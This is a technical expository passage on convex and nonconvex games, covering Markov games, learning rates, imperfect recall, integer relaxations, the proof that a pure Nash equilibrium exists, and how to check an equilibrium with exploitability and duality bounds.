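Barakat and colleagues also state that a Markov perfect equilibrium exists, meaning one joint policy that is an equilibrium from every starting state. This holds for additive costs but not for convex costs in general. A single player with cost (μ(B) − 1/4)² in the two-state example is a counterexample. Starting from A, the player can reach a cost of zero by switching states with probability 1/2 at each step. Starting from B, the first step alone gives B a frequency of 1/2, so the unique best policy is to leave at once and then stay in A. From A, that policy never visits B and has cost 1/16, so no single policy is best from both states. The limiting argument produces an equilibrium for each starting state, but these can be different policies.

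The paper presents general utility Markov games as an extension of convex Markov games. A player's cost may depend on the occupancy measures of all players, for example on how well a team covers an area. The main assumption, restated for costs, is that each cost is jointly convex in all the occupancy measures. Convexity in the player's own measure is not enough because a player who changes its policy also changes how often the others visit each state. Two players who share a state visit B with the same frequency b. If each earns the product of their frequencies, its cost is −b², which is concave, so a policy that no small change improves need not be a best response. Barakat and colleagues exclude such products.

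The extension adds less generality than it seems to. Since the players share the state, player j's frequency of an action in state s is its probability of choosing that action there multiplied by the total frequency of s. With player j's policy fixed, this is linear in player i's occupancy measure. Substituting these expressions into a jointly convex cost therefore gives a cost that is convex in player i's own measure, and the game is a convex Markov game whose costs also depend on the others' policies. The wider formulation is still useful for learning, because players can estimate their separate occupancy measures more easily than the frequencies of joint actions.

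### How fast players can learn

Gradient domination alone does not guarantee that simultaneous gradient steps converge. For example, matching pennies is a Markov game with a single state, and gradient methods can cycle on it. Barakat and colleagues prove convergence for potential games, in which one function changes by exactly as much as a deviating player's own cost. The main example is a team with a common goal. For other games, the condition is restrictive and may even require that actions do not affect the transitions.

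In a potential game, every player's gradient step reduces the same function. If the players know their exact gradients, their largest regret, averaged over the steps, falls to ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If they must estimate the gradients from samples, the number of sampled state-action pairs grows as 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, when a simulator can start from any state, and as 1/ε⁵ when the players can only follow their current policies from the game's own starting states.

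The number of steps depends on the sum of the players' action counts, not their product. For ten players with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is almost ten million. The players update at the same time, but they must share their estimated occupancy measures if their costs depend on them.

Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, study two players with exactly opposed costs. They also work with policies, because if the players chose occupancy measures, each player's feasible set would depend on the other's choice. They subtract a small multiple of the squared length of the maximising player's occupancy measure from the cost. That player then has a single best response that changes smoothly with the opponent's policy, which prevents the abrupt switching that makes players cycle in matching pennies.

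Barakat and colleagues give two methods. In one, the maximising player takes many gradient steps for each step of the minimising player, and in the other, the players alternate with step sizes of different magnitudes. Both methods find an ε-Nash equilibrium in a number of steps and samples polynomial in 1/ε, the number of states, the sum of the two players' numbers of actions, and 1/(1 − γ). The extra term changes the game slightly, so its weight has to be small when the desired error is small. They expect that a method without the extra term could also work for zero-sum games, but would take longer and guarantee a good policy for only one of the two players.

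## Problems that need reformulation and problems that do not fit

Whether a problem is a convex game depends on the variables used to describe it. For example, a linear quadratic regulator is convex in the controls but not in the feedback gains, and a Markov decision process is convex in the occupancy measure but not in the policy. The average of any two allowed choices must be allowed, and each player's cost must be convex in that player's own choice for every choice the others can make. If a problem doesn't meet these conditions, the analyst can look for better variables or accept a weaker kind of answer.

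### Testing a new problem

To show that a problem is not convex, it is enough to find two allowed choices whose midpoint is forbidden or costs more than the two do on average. Proving convexity takes more work. If the cost is twice differentiable, one can check that its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the player's own action is positive semidefinite everywhere in the set. It is often easier to build the cost from convex pieces, because sums of convex functions, the maximum of several convex functions, and convex functions of linear expressions are all convex.

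A power station chooses its output xₜ for each hour while its rivals produce zₜ. Fuel costs 3xₜ², the price is 50 − xₜ − zₜ, and the cost of wear is proportional to the largest hourly change |xₜ − xₜ₋₁|. Subtracting revenue adds xₜ² + xₜzₜ − 50xₜ to the cost, which is convex in xₜ for any zₜ. Each hourly change is linear in the outputs, so its absolute value is convex, and so are the largest change and the total cost. Second derivatives can't establish convexity here because the absolute value has a kink at zero.

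Products of a player's own variables are the usual warning sign of nonconvexity, as with the regulator's two gains k₀ and k₁. Checking whether a polynomial cost is convex is hard in general. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) instead requires the matrix of second derivatives to equal F·Fᵀ for some matrix F of polynomials, a stricter condition that is easier to check. One can search for such an F by solving a single semidefinite program, a linear program extended to matrices that must be positive semidefinite. Some convex polynomials have no such F, so a failed search does not prove that the cost is nonconvex.

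### Games played on a tree

In poker, a player makes several decisions in a row and observes something between them. The cost is not convex in the obvious variables, the probabilities of each move at each decision. Gordon and colleagues use a small tree with four choices as an example. The player first picks a₁ or a₂, then picks a₃ or a₄ only if it picked a₂.

Suppose that, given the opponent's strategy, a₁ costs 1 on average, a₂ followed by a₃ costs 0, and a₂ followed by a₄ costs 3. If the player picks a₂ with probability p and then a₃ with probability q, its expected cost is

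(1 − p) + 3p(1 − q) = 1 + 2p − 3pq

The cost is 1 at p = q = 0 and 0 at p = q = 1, but 1.25 halfway between them. As with the policy of always staying in state A in the previous section, no small change from p = q = 0 lowers the cost, although a large change would eliminate it.

Gordon and colleagues describe the strategy by sequence weights instead. The weight of a choice is the product of the player's own move probabilities on the way to it, including the choice itself. The four weights are

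w = (1 − p, p, pq, p(1 − q))

The weights satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1, w₃ + w₄ = w₂ and w ≥ 0, which describe a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The cost is now w₁ + 3w₄, which is linear. The plans "a₁, and a₃ if it came to that" and "a₁, and a₄ if it came to that" have the same weights, (1, 0, 0, 0), so the trap disappears. Moving a small share t of the weight from that point towards (0, 1, 1, 0) lowers the cost from 1 to 1 − t. To recover the move probabilities, the player divides each weight by the weight of the choice before it, so q = w₃/w₂.

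Any tree game works the same way as long as the players forget nothing. At each observation, the weights of the available choices add up to the weight of the player's previous choice. If several observations can follow one choice, each receives the full weight, because the opponents and chance decide which of them occurs. The probability of an ending is the product of one weight from each player and the probabilities of the chance events. Each player's expected cost is therefore linear in its own weights, and the game is multilinear. The number of weights equals the number of choices in the tree, while the number of complete plans can grow exponentially. Zheng and colleagues note that polynomial-time methods exist for two-player zero-sum tree games with perfect recall.

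### Players who forget

Perfect recall means that a player remembers everything it has observed and done. Formally, if a player cannot tell two positions apart, it must have made the same moves on the way to both. Without this condition, a player can face the same decision after two different earlier choices of its own, and it must use the same move probabilities in both cases.

Suppose a player picks left or right, forgets its choice, and picks again. Two partners who cannot communicate are in the same position if we treat them as one player. The player can plan to pick left twice or right twice, but it cannot achieve the average of these plans, which puts probability 1/2 on each, because it cannot match its second pick to a first pick it has forgotten. Independent picks always satisfy P(LL)·P(RR) = P(LR)·P(RL), but the average gives 1/4 on the left side of this equation and 0 on the right.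 The set of achievable probabilities is therefore not convex.

The forgetting can also leave the game without an equilibrium. Suppose the player wins one unit if it picks the same side twice and the opponent fails to guess that side, and loses one unit otherwise. If the opponent leans towards guessing left, the only best response is right twice, and then the opponent should guess right. If the opponent guesses each side equally often, the best responses are left twice and right twice, but the opponent can beat either one by always guessing that side. A player who remembers the first pick can toss a coin once and follow it both times, which gives an equilibrium in which both players break even on average. Kuhn's theorem (1953) is the general result that, with perfect recall, randomising over whole plans and randomising separately at each decision produce the same outcomes.

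The cost can stay convex even when a player forgets. In an example of Zheng and colleagues, an absent-minded driver faces two identical junctions and cannot tell whether it has already passed the first. Turning left at both gives a payoff of 1, left and then right gives 4, and right at the first gives 0. If the driver turns left with probability x, its expected cost is −x² − 4x(1 − x) = 3x² − 4x. This is convex and smallest at x = 2/3, where the average payoff is 4/3. A driver who never randomises gets at most 1.

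In general, the expected cost is a polynomial in the move probabilities. Even deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium in move probabilities is hard, but Zheng and colleagues give a method that eventually does so. It relies on lower bounds for the costs. If a cost minus a number t equals a sum of squared polynomials plus terms that the constraints keep nonnegative, then the cost is at least t. A semidefinite program finds the best such bound for a given polynomial degree, and raising the degree brings the bounds to the true minimum.

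For games with several players, the method finds a point where no player can gain to first order, then computes every player's best response to it. If someone can gain, the method adds an inequality that excludes the point but keeps every equilibrium, and starts again. For almost all games, this ends after finitely many rounds, with an equilibrium or a proof that none exists. If no player is absent-minded like the driver, a single program with one inequality per alternative plan replaces the rounds. The original game remains nonconvex, but the ever larger problems that approximate it are convex.

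Zheng and colleagues timed that sequence on random one-player games with three options per decision. With costs of degree 6, the average time rose from under 0.1 seconds for two decisions to 28 minutes for six. Ordinary gradient steps were much faster on the larger games, but on average only 71% to 88% of random starts reached the optimum, and in some games about 1% did.

### Whole-number choices

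Suppose two firms each decide whether to open a shop in a town. Let yᵢ = 1 if firm i opens and 0 if it does not. An open shop earns 9 − 5(y₁ + y₂), so one shop alone earns 4 and two shops lose 1 each. The game has two equilibria without randomising, and exactly one firm opens in each. Each firm's choice set {0, 1} is not convex because it does not contain 1/2.

The standard remedy is a convex relaxation, which here lets yᵢ take any value between 0 and 1, as if firms could choose the size of their shops. Firm i's cost is then 5yᵢ² + 5y₁y₂ − 9yᵢ, which is convex in yᵢ, and the only equilibrium is y₁ = y₂ = 0.6, where each firm earns 1.8. But a firm in the original problem cannot open 60% of a shop. If both firms round up, both lose money, and if both round down, each would earn more by opening. The original equilibria are also not equilibria of the relaxation, since a firm facing one open shop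 would now open 40% of a shop.

The relaxation changes if we rewrite the cost. When yᵢ is 0 or 1, yᵢ² equals yᵢ, so we can also write firm i's cost as 5y₁y₂ − 4yᵢ. Allowing fractions in this version keeps both pure equilibria and adds y₁ = y₂ = 0.8, where each firm's expected profit is zero. The fractions are now probabilities of opening, and 0.8 is the mixed equilibrium of the original game. So the meaning of a fractional answer depends on which formula the analyst relaxed.

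*Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players* (Harwood and Papageorgiou, 2025) studies a larger version in which each firm picks markets to enter within a resource budget. It cites Harks and Schwarz's result that a point of such a game is an equilibrium if and only if it is one after each action set is replaced by its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull can be hard to describe. If two markets each need 2 units of the resource and the firm has 3, allowing fractions permits (1, 1/2), which is outside the hull of the feasible choices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Network flows avoid this difficulty when demands and capacities are whole numbers, because the corners of the set of feasible flows then have whole-number coordinates.

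Another common approach writes yᵢ = 0 or 1 as the equation yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) = 0 and then solves all the players' first-order conditions together. Harwood and Papageorgiou show that every feasible point then satisfies these conditions. The equation's multiplier γ, which can take any value, adds γ(1 − 2yᵢ) to the slope of the player's objective. Since 1 − 2yᵢ is 1 or −1, there is a γ that cancels any given slope, so the conditions do not distinguish equilibria from other feasible points.

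Their own method does not require convexity. It keeps a list of alternative plans and finds the joint action that leaves the least to gain from switching to a listed plan. It computes the best alternative to that joint action, adds it to the list, and repeats until the possible gain is nearly zero. Each step requires solving a nonconvex problem exactly, and their solver could do this even with 1,000 yes-or-no variables. All 600 random games, with 5 to 50 firms and 10 or 20 markets, had an equilibrium within the tolerance, and the method usually found it in one round.

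Harwood and Papageorgiou call this somewhat surprising and know of no theorem that explains it. Part of it has a simple explanation. All firms in a market face the same price, so when one firm deviates, a single function changes by exactly as much as that firm's cost, as in the potential games of the previous section. There are finitely many joint actions, so this function has a minimum, which is an equilibrium. But the experiment looked for a normalized equilibrium, a stricter type that comes up again with shared constraints, and this argument does not guarantee that one exists.

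### Keeping a distance

Suppose a ship must stay at least 1 km from another ship at the origin. It may be 1 km north or 1 km south of the other ship, but the midpoint of those positions is a collision, so the allowed region is not convex. The region is the plane with a disc cut out, and its convex hull is the entire plane, so relaxing the constraint to the hull removes it. If the ship's cost is its squared distance from a point 0.4 km south of the other ship, the relaxed solution puts it at that point, with zero cost but inside the forbidden disc.

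Linearising the distance constraint keeps the ships far enough apart but rules out some safe positions. Let x be the ship's position, x′ the other ship's position, and n the unit vector from the other ship to the ship's current planned position. The constraint n·(x − x′) ≥ 1 is linear in x and implies that the distance is at least 1 km, but it also restricts the ship to one side of the other. If the current plan is 1 km north of the other ship, the ship must stay at least 1 km north, where its lowest cost is 1.4² = 1.96. Passing to the south would have a cost of 0.36. Linearising again at the new plan gives the same constraint, so repetition does not help. In a game, the result is at best an equilibrium among plans that keep to the chosen sides, and analysts usually have to try several starting plans to compare the sides.

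Li's aircraft model avoided the problem by charging for the risk of a collision, which makes collisions expensive without ruling them out.

### Policies given by neural networks

The parameters of a neural network can be any real numbers, so the action set is convex, but the cost is not. A small example is a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the network should return its input unchanged, the cost is (ab − 1)². This cost is 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but 1 at their average, (0, 0). Larger networks have the same problem because swapping two internal units leaves the output unchanged, while averaging the original and swapped parameters generally changes it.

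Daskalakis gives generative adversarial networks as an example in *Game Theory & Machine Learning*. One network, the generator, produces artificial images, and the other, the discriminator, is trained to tell them from real ones. Each player's cost is nonconvex in its own parameters, and a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Gradient descent on a single network finds local minima that usually work well in practice, but it tends to cycle or behave chaotically when two or more networks train against one another.

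An analyst can linearise a network around its current parameters, but the resulting problem is reliable only for small changes to those parameters. The analyst can also let the player choose the network's outputs directly. The squared error is convex in the outputs, but the solution may be a function that the network cannot produce with any parameters.

### Equilibria without convexity

Daskalakis (2022) argues in *Non-Concave Games* that assuming convex costs is as restrictive for games as it is for single decision makers. The essay appears in *One Hundred Years of Game Theory* (2026), a book from a Nobel symposium held in the winter of 2021. In an example from Daskalakis's slides, two players choose numbers between −1 and 1. Player 1 wants to be far from player 2 and has cost −(x₁ − x₂)², while player 2 wants to be close and has cost (x₁ − x₂)². Player 2's best response is always x₂ = x₁,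 but player 1 would then move away, so the game has no ordinary equilibrium.

A mixed equilibrium does exist. Player 1 chooses −1 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 chooses 0. Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever action sets are compact and costs are continuous, but players may have to randomise over infinitely many actions. A mixed equilibrium also assumes that players can randomise and that they care about the average cost, which may suit a poker player better than a firm that builds one factory. Without compact sets, even a mixed equilibrium can fail to exist, as when two players each name a number and the larger number wins.

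In a local Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by a small change of action. Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026) point out in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* that the same game on [0, 1] has no local Nash equilibrium. Player 2 can gain by a small change unless x₂ = x₁, in which case player 1 gains by any small change.

A first-order Nash equilibrium is weaker. It requires only that, to first order, no player can reduce its cost by moving in any feasible direction. Such a point always exists if the action sets are compact and convex and the costs have continuous derivatives. In the example, these points are exactly those with x₁ = x₂, where both slopes are zero. They are also the worst possible outcomes for player 1, who could move to an end of the interval and reduce its cost by at least 1. Some sources, including Daskalakis's slides, also use "local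 Nash equilibrium" for the first-order kind, so one paper can state that local equilibria always exist and another that they may not.

First-order equilibria are also hard to compute. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that when shared constraints are allowed, any method that relies on values and gradients may need exponentially many evaluations, even for two players with opposed costs. Kosohorská and colleagues extend the STON'R algorithm from two-player zero-sum games to any number of players. The algorithm starts at a corner of a box and works through the coordinates one at a time, sometimes undoing earlier progress. It converges under smoothness and other mild assumptions, but it is not guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

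## Why a pure equilibrium exists and how to check one

Some of the games in the previous section have no equilibrium unless players randomise, and some have none even then. In a convex game, every action set is convex and every cost is convex in the player's own action. If the action sets are also nonempty and compact, and every cost is continuous in all players' actions together, the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses one action and does not randomise.

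Economists often call this result the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*. Narahari (2012), in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium*, credits it to Debreu alone, whose 1952 theorem covers it. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended Kakutani's theorem, the main tool of the proof, to infinite-dimensional spaces and applied it to mixed strategies. Ky Fan is also credited with this extension, which Delatte (2022) proves in *The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Ky Fan fixed point theorem*. Rosen's first theorem of 1965 gives existence when a common constraint links the players' choices, which a later section covers.

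### The existence proof

Player i's best responses to the others' actions x₋ᵢ form a set Bᵢ(x₋ᵢ). For a chemical firm, this set contains a single output. In matching pennies, it is {1} when q is above 1/2, {0} when q is below 1/2, and the whole interval [0, 1] when q = 1/2. The proof establishes three properties of these sets.

A player always has a best response, because a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches its minimum.

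The set of best responses is convex. Suppose y and z both have the lowest possible cost m. Any point λy + (1 − λ)z between them belongs to Xᵢ, and its cost is at most λm + (1 − λ)m = m. The cost cannot be lower than m, so the point is also a best response. This step also works under Debreu's looser condition on costs.

The third property is that the best responses have a closed graph: if the others' actions converge and the player's best responses to them converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the actions. Let the others' actions x₋ᵢᵏ converge to x₋ᵢ as k grows, and let the best responses yᵏ converge to y. For any alternative z in Xᵢ,

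fᵢ(yᵏ, x₋ᵢᵏ) ≤ fᵢ(z, x₋ᵢᵏ)

By continuity, both sides converge, so fᵢ(y, x₋ᵢ) ≤ fᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ). Since z could be any action, y is a best response to x₋ᵢ. For example, in matching pennies, player 1's best response is p = 1 when q is 0.6, 0.51 or 0.501, and p = 1 is still one of the best responses at q = 0.5. The set of best responses may suddenly grow at a limit, but it still contains the limit of any convergent sequence of best responses leading up to it.

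Let B(x) be the set of joint actions in which every player plays a best response to x. It is the product of the sets Bᵢ(x₋ᵢ), so it has the same three properties. By Kakutani's theorem (1941), if S is a nonempty, compact, convex set and a rule with a closed graph assigns to each point of S a nonempty convex subset of S, then some point x* belongs to the subset assigned to it. Applying the theorem to B on the set of all joint actions gives a point x* in B(x*). Each xᵢ* is then a best response to x₋ᵢ*, so x* is a Nash equilibrium. Nash used these steps for mixed strategies in 1950 and thanked David Gale for suggesting Kakutani's theorem.

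In one dimension, we can see why such a point exists. The two chemical firms are identical, so if an output is a best response to itself, both firms producing it is an equilibrium. The graph of a firm's best response against its rival's output, with both axes running from 0 to 6, starts at 6 on the left edge and ends at 3 on the right edge. The diagonal rises from 0 to 6, so an unbroken curve between those endpoints must cross it, and this one crosses at 4. If a player has several best responses to some action, the graph has a vertical piece there, and convexity ensures that this piece has no gap for the diagonal to pass through.

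In higher dimensions, the simplest case is Brouwer's theorem, already used for convex Markov games, which says that a continuous function from a compact convex set to itself leaves some point unchanged. Narahari proves it for a triangle whose points are lists of three nonnegative numbers that add up to 1, such as the mixed strategies of a player with three options. Suppose the function moves every point. The numbers still add up to 1 afterwards, so at least one of them must fall. Cut the triangle into many small ones and label each of their corners 1, 2 or 3, for the first number in the list that falls there. By Sperner's lemma, at least one small triangle has all three labels. As the cuts become finer, some of these triangles shrink towards a single point, where by continuity no number rises. The total stays at 1, so no number falls either, and the function leaves this point unchanged, which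 contradicts the assumption.

Convexity lets us get from Brouwer's theorem to an equilibrium without Kakutani's. Starting from a joint action x, let each player i choose the yᵢ that minimises

fᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) + |yᵢ − xᵢ|²

The added term makes each player's choice unique, and the closed-graph argument shows that this choice changes continuously with x. By Brouwer's theorem, there is a joint action x* from which no player moves. Suppose player i could lower its cost fᵢ by δ > 0 by switching to an action z. By convexity, moving a fraction t of the way to z would lower its cost by at least tδ, while the added term would be only t²|z − xᵢ*|². For small t the saving is larger, so player i would move, which contradicts the choice of x*. Hence x* is an equilibrium. In matching pennies, this procedure maps (p, q) to (p + 2q − 1, q − 2p + 1), with values cut off at 0 and 1, and its only fixed point is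 (1/2, 1/2).

Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) add a similar quadratic term in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*, where they study how hard it is to find such points. The section on computing an equilibrium covers that question.

Glicksberg approximates an infinite-dimensional set by finite-dimensional pieces, applies Kakutani's theorem to each, and takes a limit. This proves that the mixed equilibria of the previous section exist. A player who randomises over a continuum of actions chooses a probability distribution. The set of distributions is compact and convex in a suitable sense, and the expected cost is linear in the player's own distribution. As in finite games, the mixed equilibrium is a pure equilibrium of a larger convex game.

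### What goes wrong without each condition

Suppose two players can choose any real numbers and have costs

f₁ = (x₁ − x₂ − 1)²

f₂ = (x₂ − x₁ − 1)²

Each player wants to be exactly 1 ahead of the other. Both always have a best response, but x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁ + 1 cannot both hold, so there is no equilibrium. If the choices must lie between 0 and M, the only equilibrium is (M, M), where each player has a cost of 1 and would choose a larger value if allowed. As in the linear quadratic game without an equilibrium, the limits alone determine the players' choices.

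A game with unbounded action sets can still have an equilibrium. If the chemical firms had no upper limit on output, a firm's best response to x₂ ≥ 0 would be 6 − x₂/2, or 0 if that is negative. This is always between 0 and 6, so the equilibrium of the game with limits is also an equilibrium without them. The paper on *the generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* replaces compactness with coerciveness conditions, which ensure that players have no reason to choose ever more extreme actions. A set can also fail to be compact if it is missing part of its boundary. A player who must choose x₁ > 0 and whose cost is x₁ has no best response, because there is always a smaller positive number.

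Narahari gives a game with compact but nonconvex action sets, in which two players each choose a point on the unit circle. Player 1 wants to be far from player 2, and player 2 wants to be close to player 1. If they choose the same point, player 1 wants to move, and otherwise player 2 does, so there is no pure equilibrium. This happens because the circle excludes the interior of the disc. On the circle, the squared distance is 2 − 2x₁·x₂, so we can describe the same preferences by the costs x₁·x₂ for player 1 and −x₁·x₂ for player 2, which are linear in each player's own action. If players with these costs could choose any point of the filled disc, both choosing the centre would be an equilibrium.

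A game with convex strategy sets can still lack a pure equilibrium if a player's cost is not convex. The pursuit game from the previous section, with costs −(x₁ − x₂)² for player 1 and (x₁ − x₂)² for player 2, has no pure equilibrium. If both players choose from [0, 1], player 1's best response is 1 when x₂ is below 1/2 and 0 when x₂ is above 1/2. At x₂ = 1/2, both 0 and 1 are best responses but the points between them are not, so the set of best responses is not convex and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

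A pure equilibrium may not exist if one player's cost jumps when the other's action crosses a threshold. Suppose both players choose from [0, 1]. Player 1's cost is x₁ if x₂ ≤ 1/2 and −x₁ if x₂ > 1/2, and player 2's cost is (x₂ + x₁ − 1)². Both costs are convex in the player's own action. Player 1's best response is 0 when x₂ ≤ 1/2 and 1 otherwise, while player 2's is 1 − x₁. There is no pure equilibrium, because if player 1 chooses 0, player 2 chooses 1, which makes player 1 switch to 1, then player 2 to 0, and then player 1 back to 0. The best responses do not have a closed graph, since player 1's is 1 for every x₂ above 1/2 but 0 at 1/2.

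Price competition has jumps too, because a firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses all its customers. Let two firms choose prices between 0 and 10 for the same good. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm and split it equally if the prices are the same. Firm 1 produces for free, and firm 2 at a cost of 1 per unit. No pair of prices is an equilibrium:

- If firm 1 is cheaper, it can raise its price slightly and keep all the customers.
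- If the prices are equal and positive, firm 1 can nearly double its sales revenue by charging slightly less. If both are 0, firm 2 loses money and would charge more.
- If firm 2 is cheaper and charges less than 1, it loses money and would charge more. If it charges at least 1, firm 1 would undercut it.

These costs are not convex, because a convex function cannot jump in the interior of an interval. They do satisfy Debreu's looser condition, since a firm's profit never falls and then rises again as its own price increases, but their jumps prevent an equilibrium.

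If both firms had a cost of 1, charging 1 each would be an equilibrium despite the jumps. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) reviews conditions that can replace continuity in such cases. One pair applies when the action sets are compact and convex and payoffs meet Debreu's condition. First, each player must be able to secure almost its current payoff even if the others change their actions slightly. A firm making a profit can do this by lowering its price a little. Second, if a player's payoff suddenly drops at the limit of a sequence of joint actions, some other player's payoff must suddenly rise there.

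With unequal costs, the second condition fails at a price of 1. If firm 2 charges 1, firm 1's profit approaches 1 as its price rises towards 1, then drops to 1/2 when the prices are equal. Firm 2 gets the other half of the customers but earns nothing, because it sells at cost. If customers instead bought from firm 1 whenever prices were equal, both firms charging 1 would be an equilibrium.

### Why players need not randomise

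In any game, a player cannot gain by randomising if the others' strategies are fixed and independent of its own choice. The expected cost of randomising is an average over the actions in the mix, so the action in the mix with the lowest expected cost does at least as well.

With a convex cost, the average action also does at least as well as the mix. This is Jensen's inequality:

fᵢ(E[xᵢ], x₋ᵢ) ≤ E[fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ)]

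Here E denotes the average over player i's random choice, and player i can choose the average action E[xᵢ] because Xᵢ is closed and convex. If the others also randomise, independently of player i, the inequality holds for each of their possible actions and therefore on average. Switching to the average action may not help a player whose random choice is correlated with the others' actions, as when a coordinator sends everyone recommendations.

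If a player's cost is strictly convex in its own action, the player has only one best response to any independent random play by the others. When this holds for every player, every Nash equilibrium is pure. The chemical firms, for example, have the pure equilibrium at (4, 4) and no mixed equilibrium.

When costs are convex but not strictly convex, mixed equilibria can exist, and replacing every player's random choice by its average may not give an equilibrium. Let both players choose from [0, 1], with costs

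f₁ = x₁(x₂ − 1/2)

f₂ = (x₂ − x₁²)²

Suppose player 1 chooses 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The average of x₁² is then 1/2, so player 2's best response is x₂ = 1/2. At x₂ = 1/2, player 1's cost is 0 whatever it does, so this is an equilibrium. If player 1 instead always chose its average action, 1/2, then x₁² would be 1/4, and player 2 could lower its cost by 1/16 by moving to 1/4. Replacing the random choice with its average leaves player 1's own cost unchanged, but it changes player 2's best response because player 2's cost is curved in x₁. The game's pure equilibrium is at x₁ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and x₂ = 1/2.

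In multilinear games the replacement is harmless if the players randomise independently, because every expected cost depends only on the average actions.

### Checking a proposed equilibrium

To find an equilibrium, we have to solve all the players' problems together. To check a proposed joint action x, we can solve them one at a time, because the other players' actions are then just numbers. The exploitability of x, the sum of the players' regrets, is

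φ(x) = Σᵢ [fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − min over yᵢ in Xᵢ of fᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ)]

Goktas and Greenwald (2022), in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, observe that each player's minimisation can be solved separately, because one player's best deviation from x does not depend on another's.

Checking a candidate equilibrium in a convex game takes one convex program per player, which minimises that player's cost with the other players' strategies fixed. These programs can run in parallel. Each is a flow problem in a routing game, an ordinary regulator problem in an open-loop linear quadratic game, and a linear program for a player with its own Markov chain and a linear cost.

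Convexity matters because numerical solvers generally look for a point that no small change improves. In a convex program such a point is a global minimum, so the computed regret is correct. Without convexity, the check can wrongly accept a joint action as an equilibrium. In the pursuit game, a gradient method that starts at (1/2, 1/2) stops at once and finds no regret, although moving to 0 or 1 would lower player 1's cost by 1/4.

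The two players from the routing section each split one unit of traffic between link A, whose travel time in hours equals its flow, and link B, which always takes 2 hours. Suppose the proposed equilibrium has player 1 sending 0.5 over A and player 2 sending 0.9. Player 1's cost is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.7. Its best response is to send 1 − 0.9/2 = 0.55 over A, which costs 0.55 × 1.45 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.6975. The same calculation for player 2 gives the second row.

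| | Flow on A | Cost | Best flow on A | Lowest cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.55 | 1.6975 | 0.0025 |
| Player 2 | 0.9 | 1.46 | 0.75 | 1.4375 | 0.0225 |

The exploitability is 0.025 hours, or 1.5 minutes, so the proposal is not an equilibrium. However, neither player can save more than 1.35 minutes per unit of traffic by changing its own split.

### Certificates from duality

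In larger problems, a solver usually stops slightly above the minimum. The regret it computes is then too small, because the true best response has a lower cost than the one it found. Duality corrects this by giving a lower bound on the minimum cost.

Let player 2 send a over A and b over B, with a and b nonnegative and a + b = 1. Its cost, when player 1 sends 0.5 over A, is a(a + 0.5) + 2b. For any number ν, consider

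a(a + 0.5) + 2b + ν(1 − a − b)

When a + b = 1, the last term is zero and the expression equals player 2's cost. Its minimum over all nonnegative a and b, whether or not they add up to 1, is therefore at most player 2's lowest cost. For ν = 2, the terms in b cancel and the minimum is 1.4375, at a = 0.75. Sending 0.75 over A has this same cost, so no split has a lower cost. The number ν is called a multiplier, and here it is the number of hours added per unit of extra traffic.

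The multiplier can be approximate. Suppose a solver stops early and returns a flow of 0.7 on A and ν = 1.98. The flow costs 1.44, so player 2 could save at least 1.46 − 1.44 = 0.02. At ν = 1.98 the minimum of the expression is 1.4324, so player 2 could save at most 1.46 − 1.4324 = 0.0276. The true regret, 0.0225, lies between these bounds. Summing the upper bounds over all players gives an upper bound on the exploitability that anyone can verify without trusting the solver.

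Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that bounds of this kind hold even for nonconvex problems, provided the multipliers of inequality constraints are nonnegative. For nonconvex problems, though, the best bound may be far below the lowest cost, so it may fail to confirm a true best response. For convex problems, the best bound equals the lowest cost under mild conditions.

For shortest paths, the multipliers are labels on the nodes. In the earlier network, the links from o to m and from m to d take 1 hour each, and the direct link from o to d takes 3. The labels are 0 at o, 1 at m and 2 at d. No link takes less time than the difference between the labels at its two ends. The times along any route from o to d therefore add up to at least 2 hours, so a driver who goes through m has no regret. The same check would work in a network with millions of routes, where comparing them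 all would be impractical.

When action sets are compact and costs are continuous, exploitability is a continuous function of the joint action, and by the existence theorem its minimum is zero. If a search produces joint actions whose exploitability tends to zero, any point they converge to is an equilibrium. If the search stops where exploitability is positive, an equilibrium still exists elsewhere.

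A joint action with a tiny exploitability can be far from every equilibrium even without the nearly flat costs mentioned earlier. Suppose two players each choose a number from [0, 1], with costs (x₁ − 0.99x₂)² and (x₂ − 0.99x₁)². At (1, 1), each player is 0.01 from its best response, and the exploitability is 0.0002. But the only equilibrium is (0, 0), at the opposite corner of the square.

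## First-order conditions and when the equilibrium is unique

The existence theorem guarantees at least one pure equilibrium, but there may be several. If each player's cost is differentiable in that player's own action, we can replace the players' separate minimisation problems with one condition on the slopes of the costs. We can then often prove that the equilibrium is unique by checking how these slopes change between joint actions.

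### One inequality for all players

The pseudo-gradient F of a game stacks each player's gradient of its own cost with respect to its own action:

F(x) = (∇₁f₁(x), …, ∇ₙfₙ(x))

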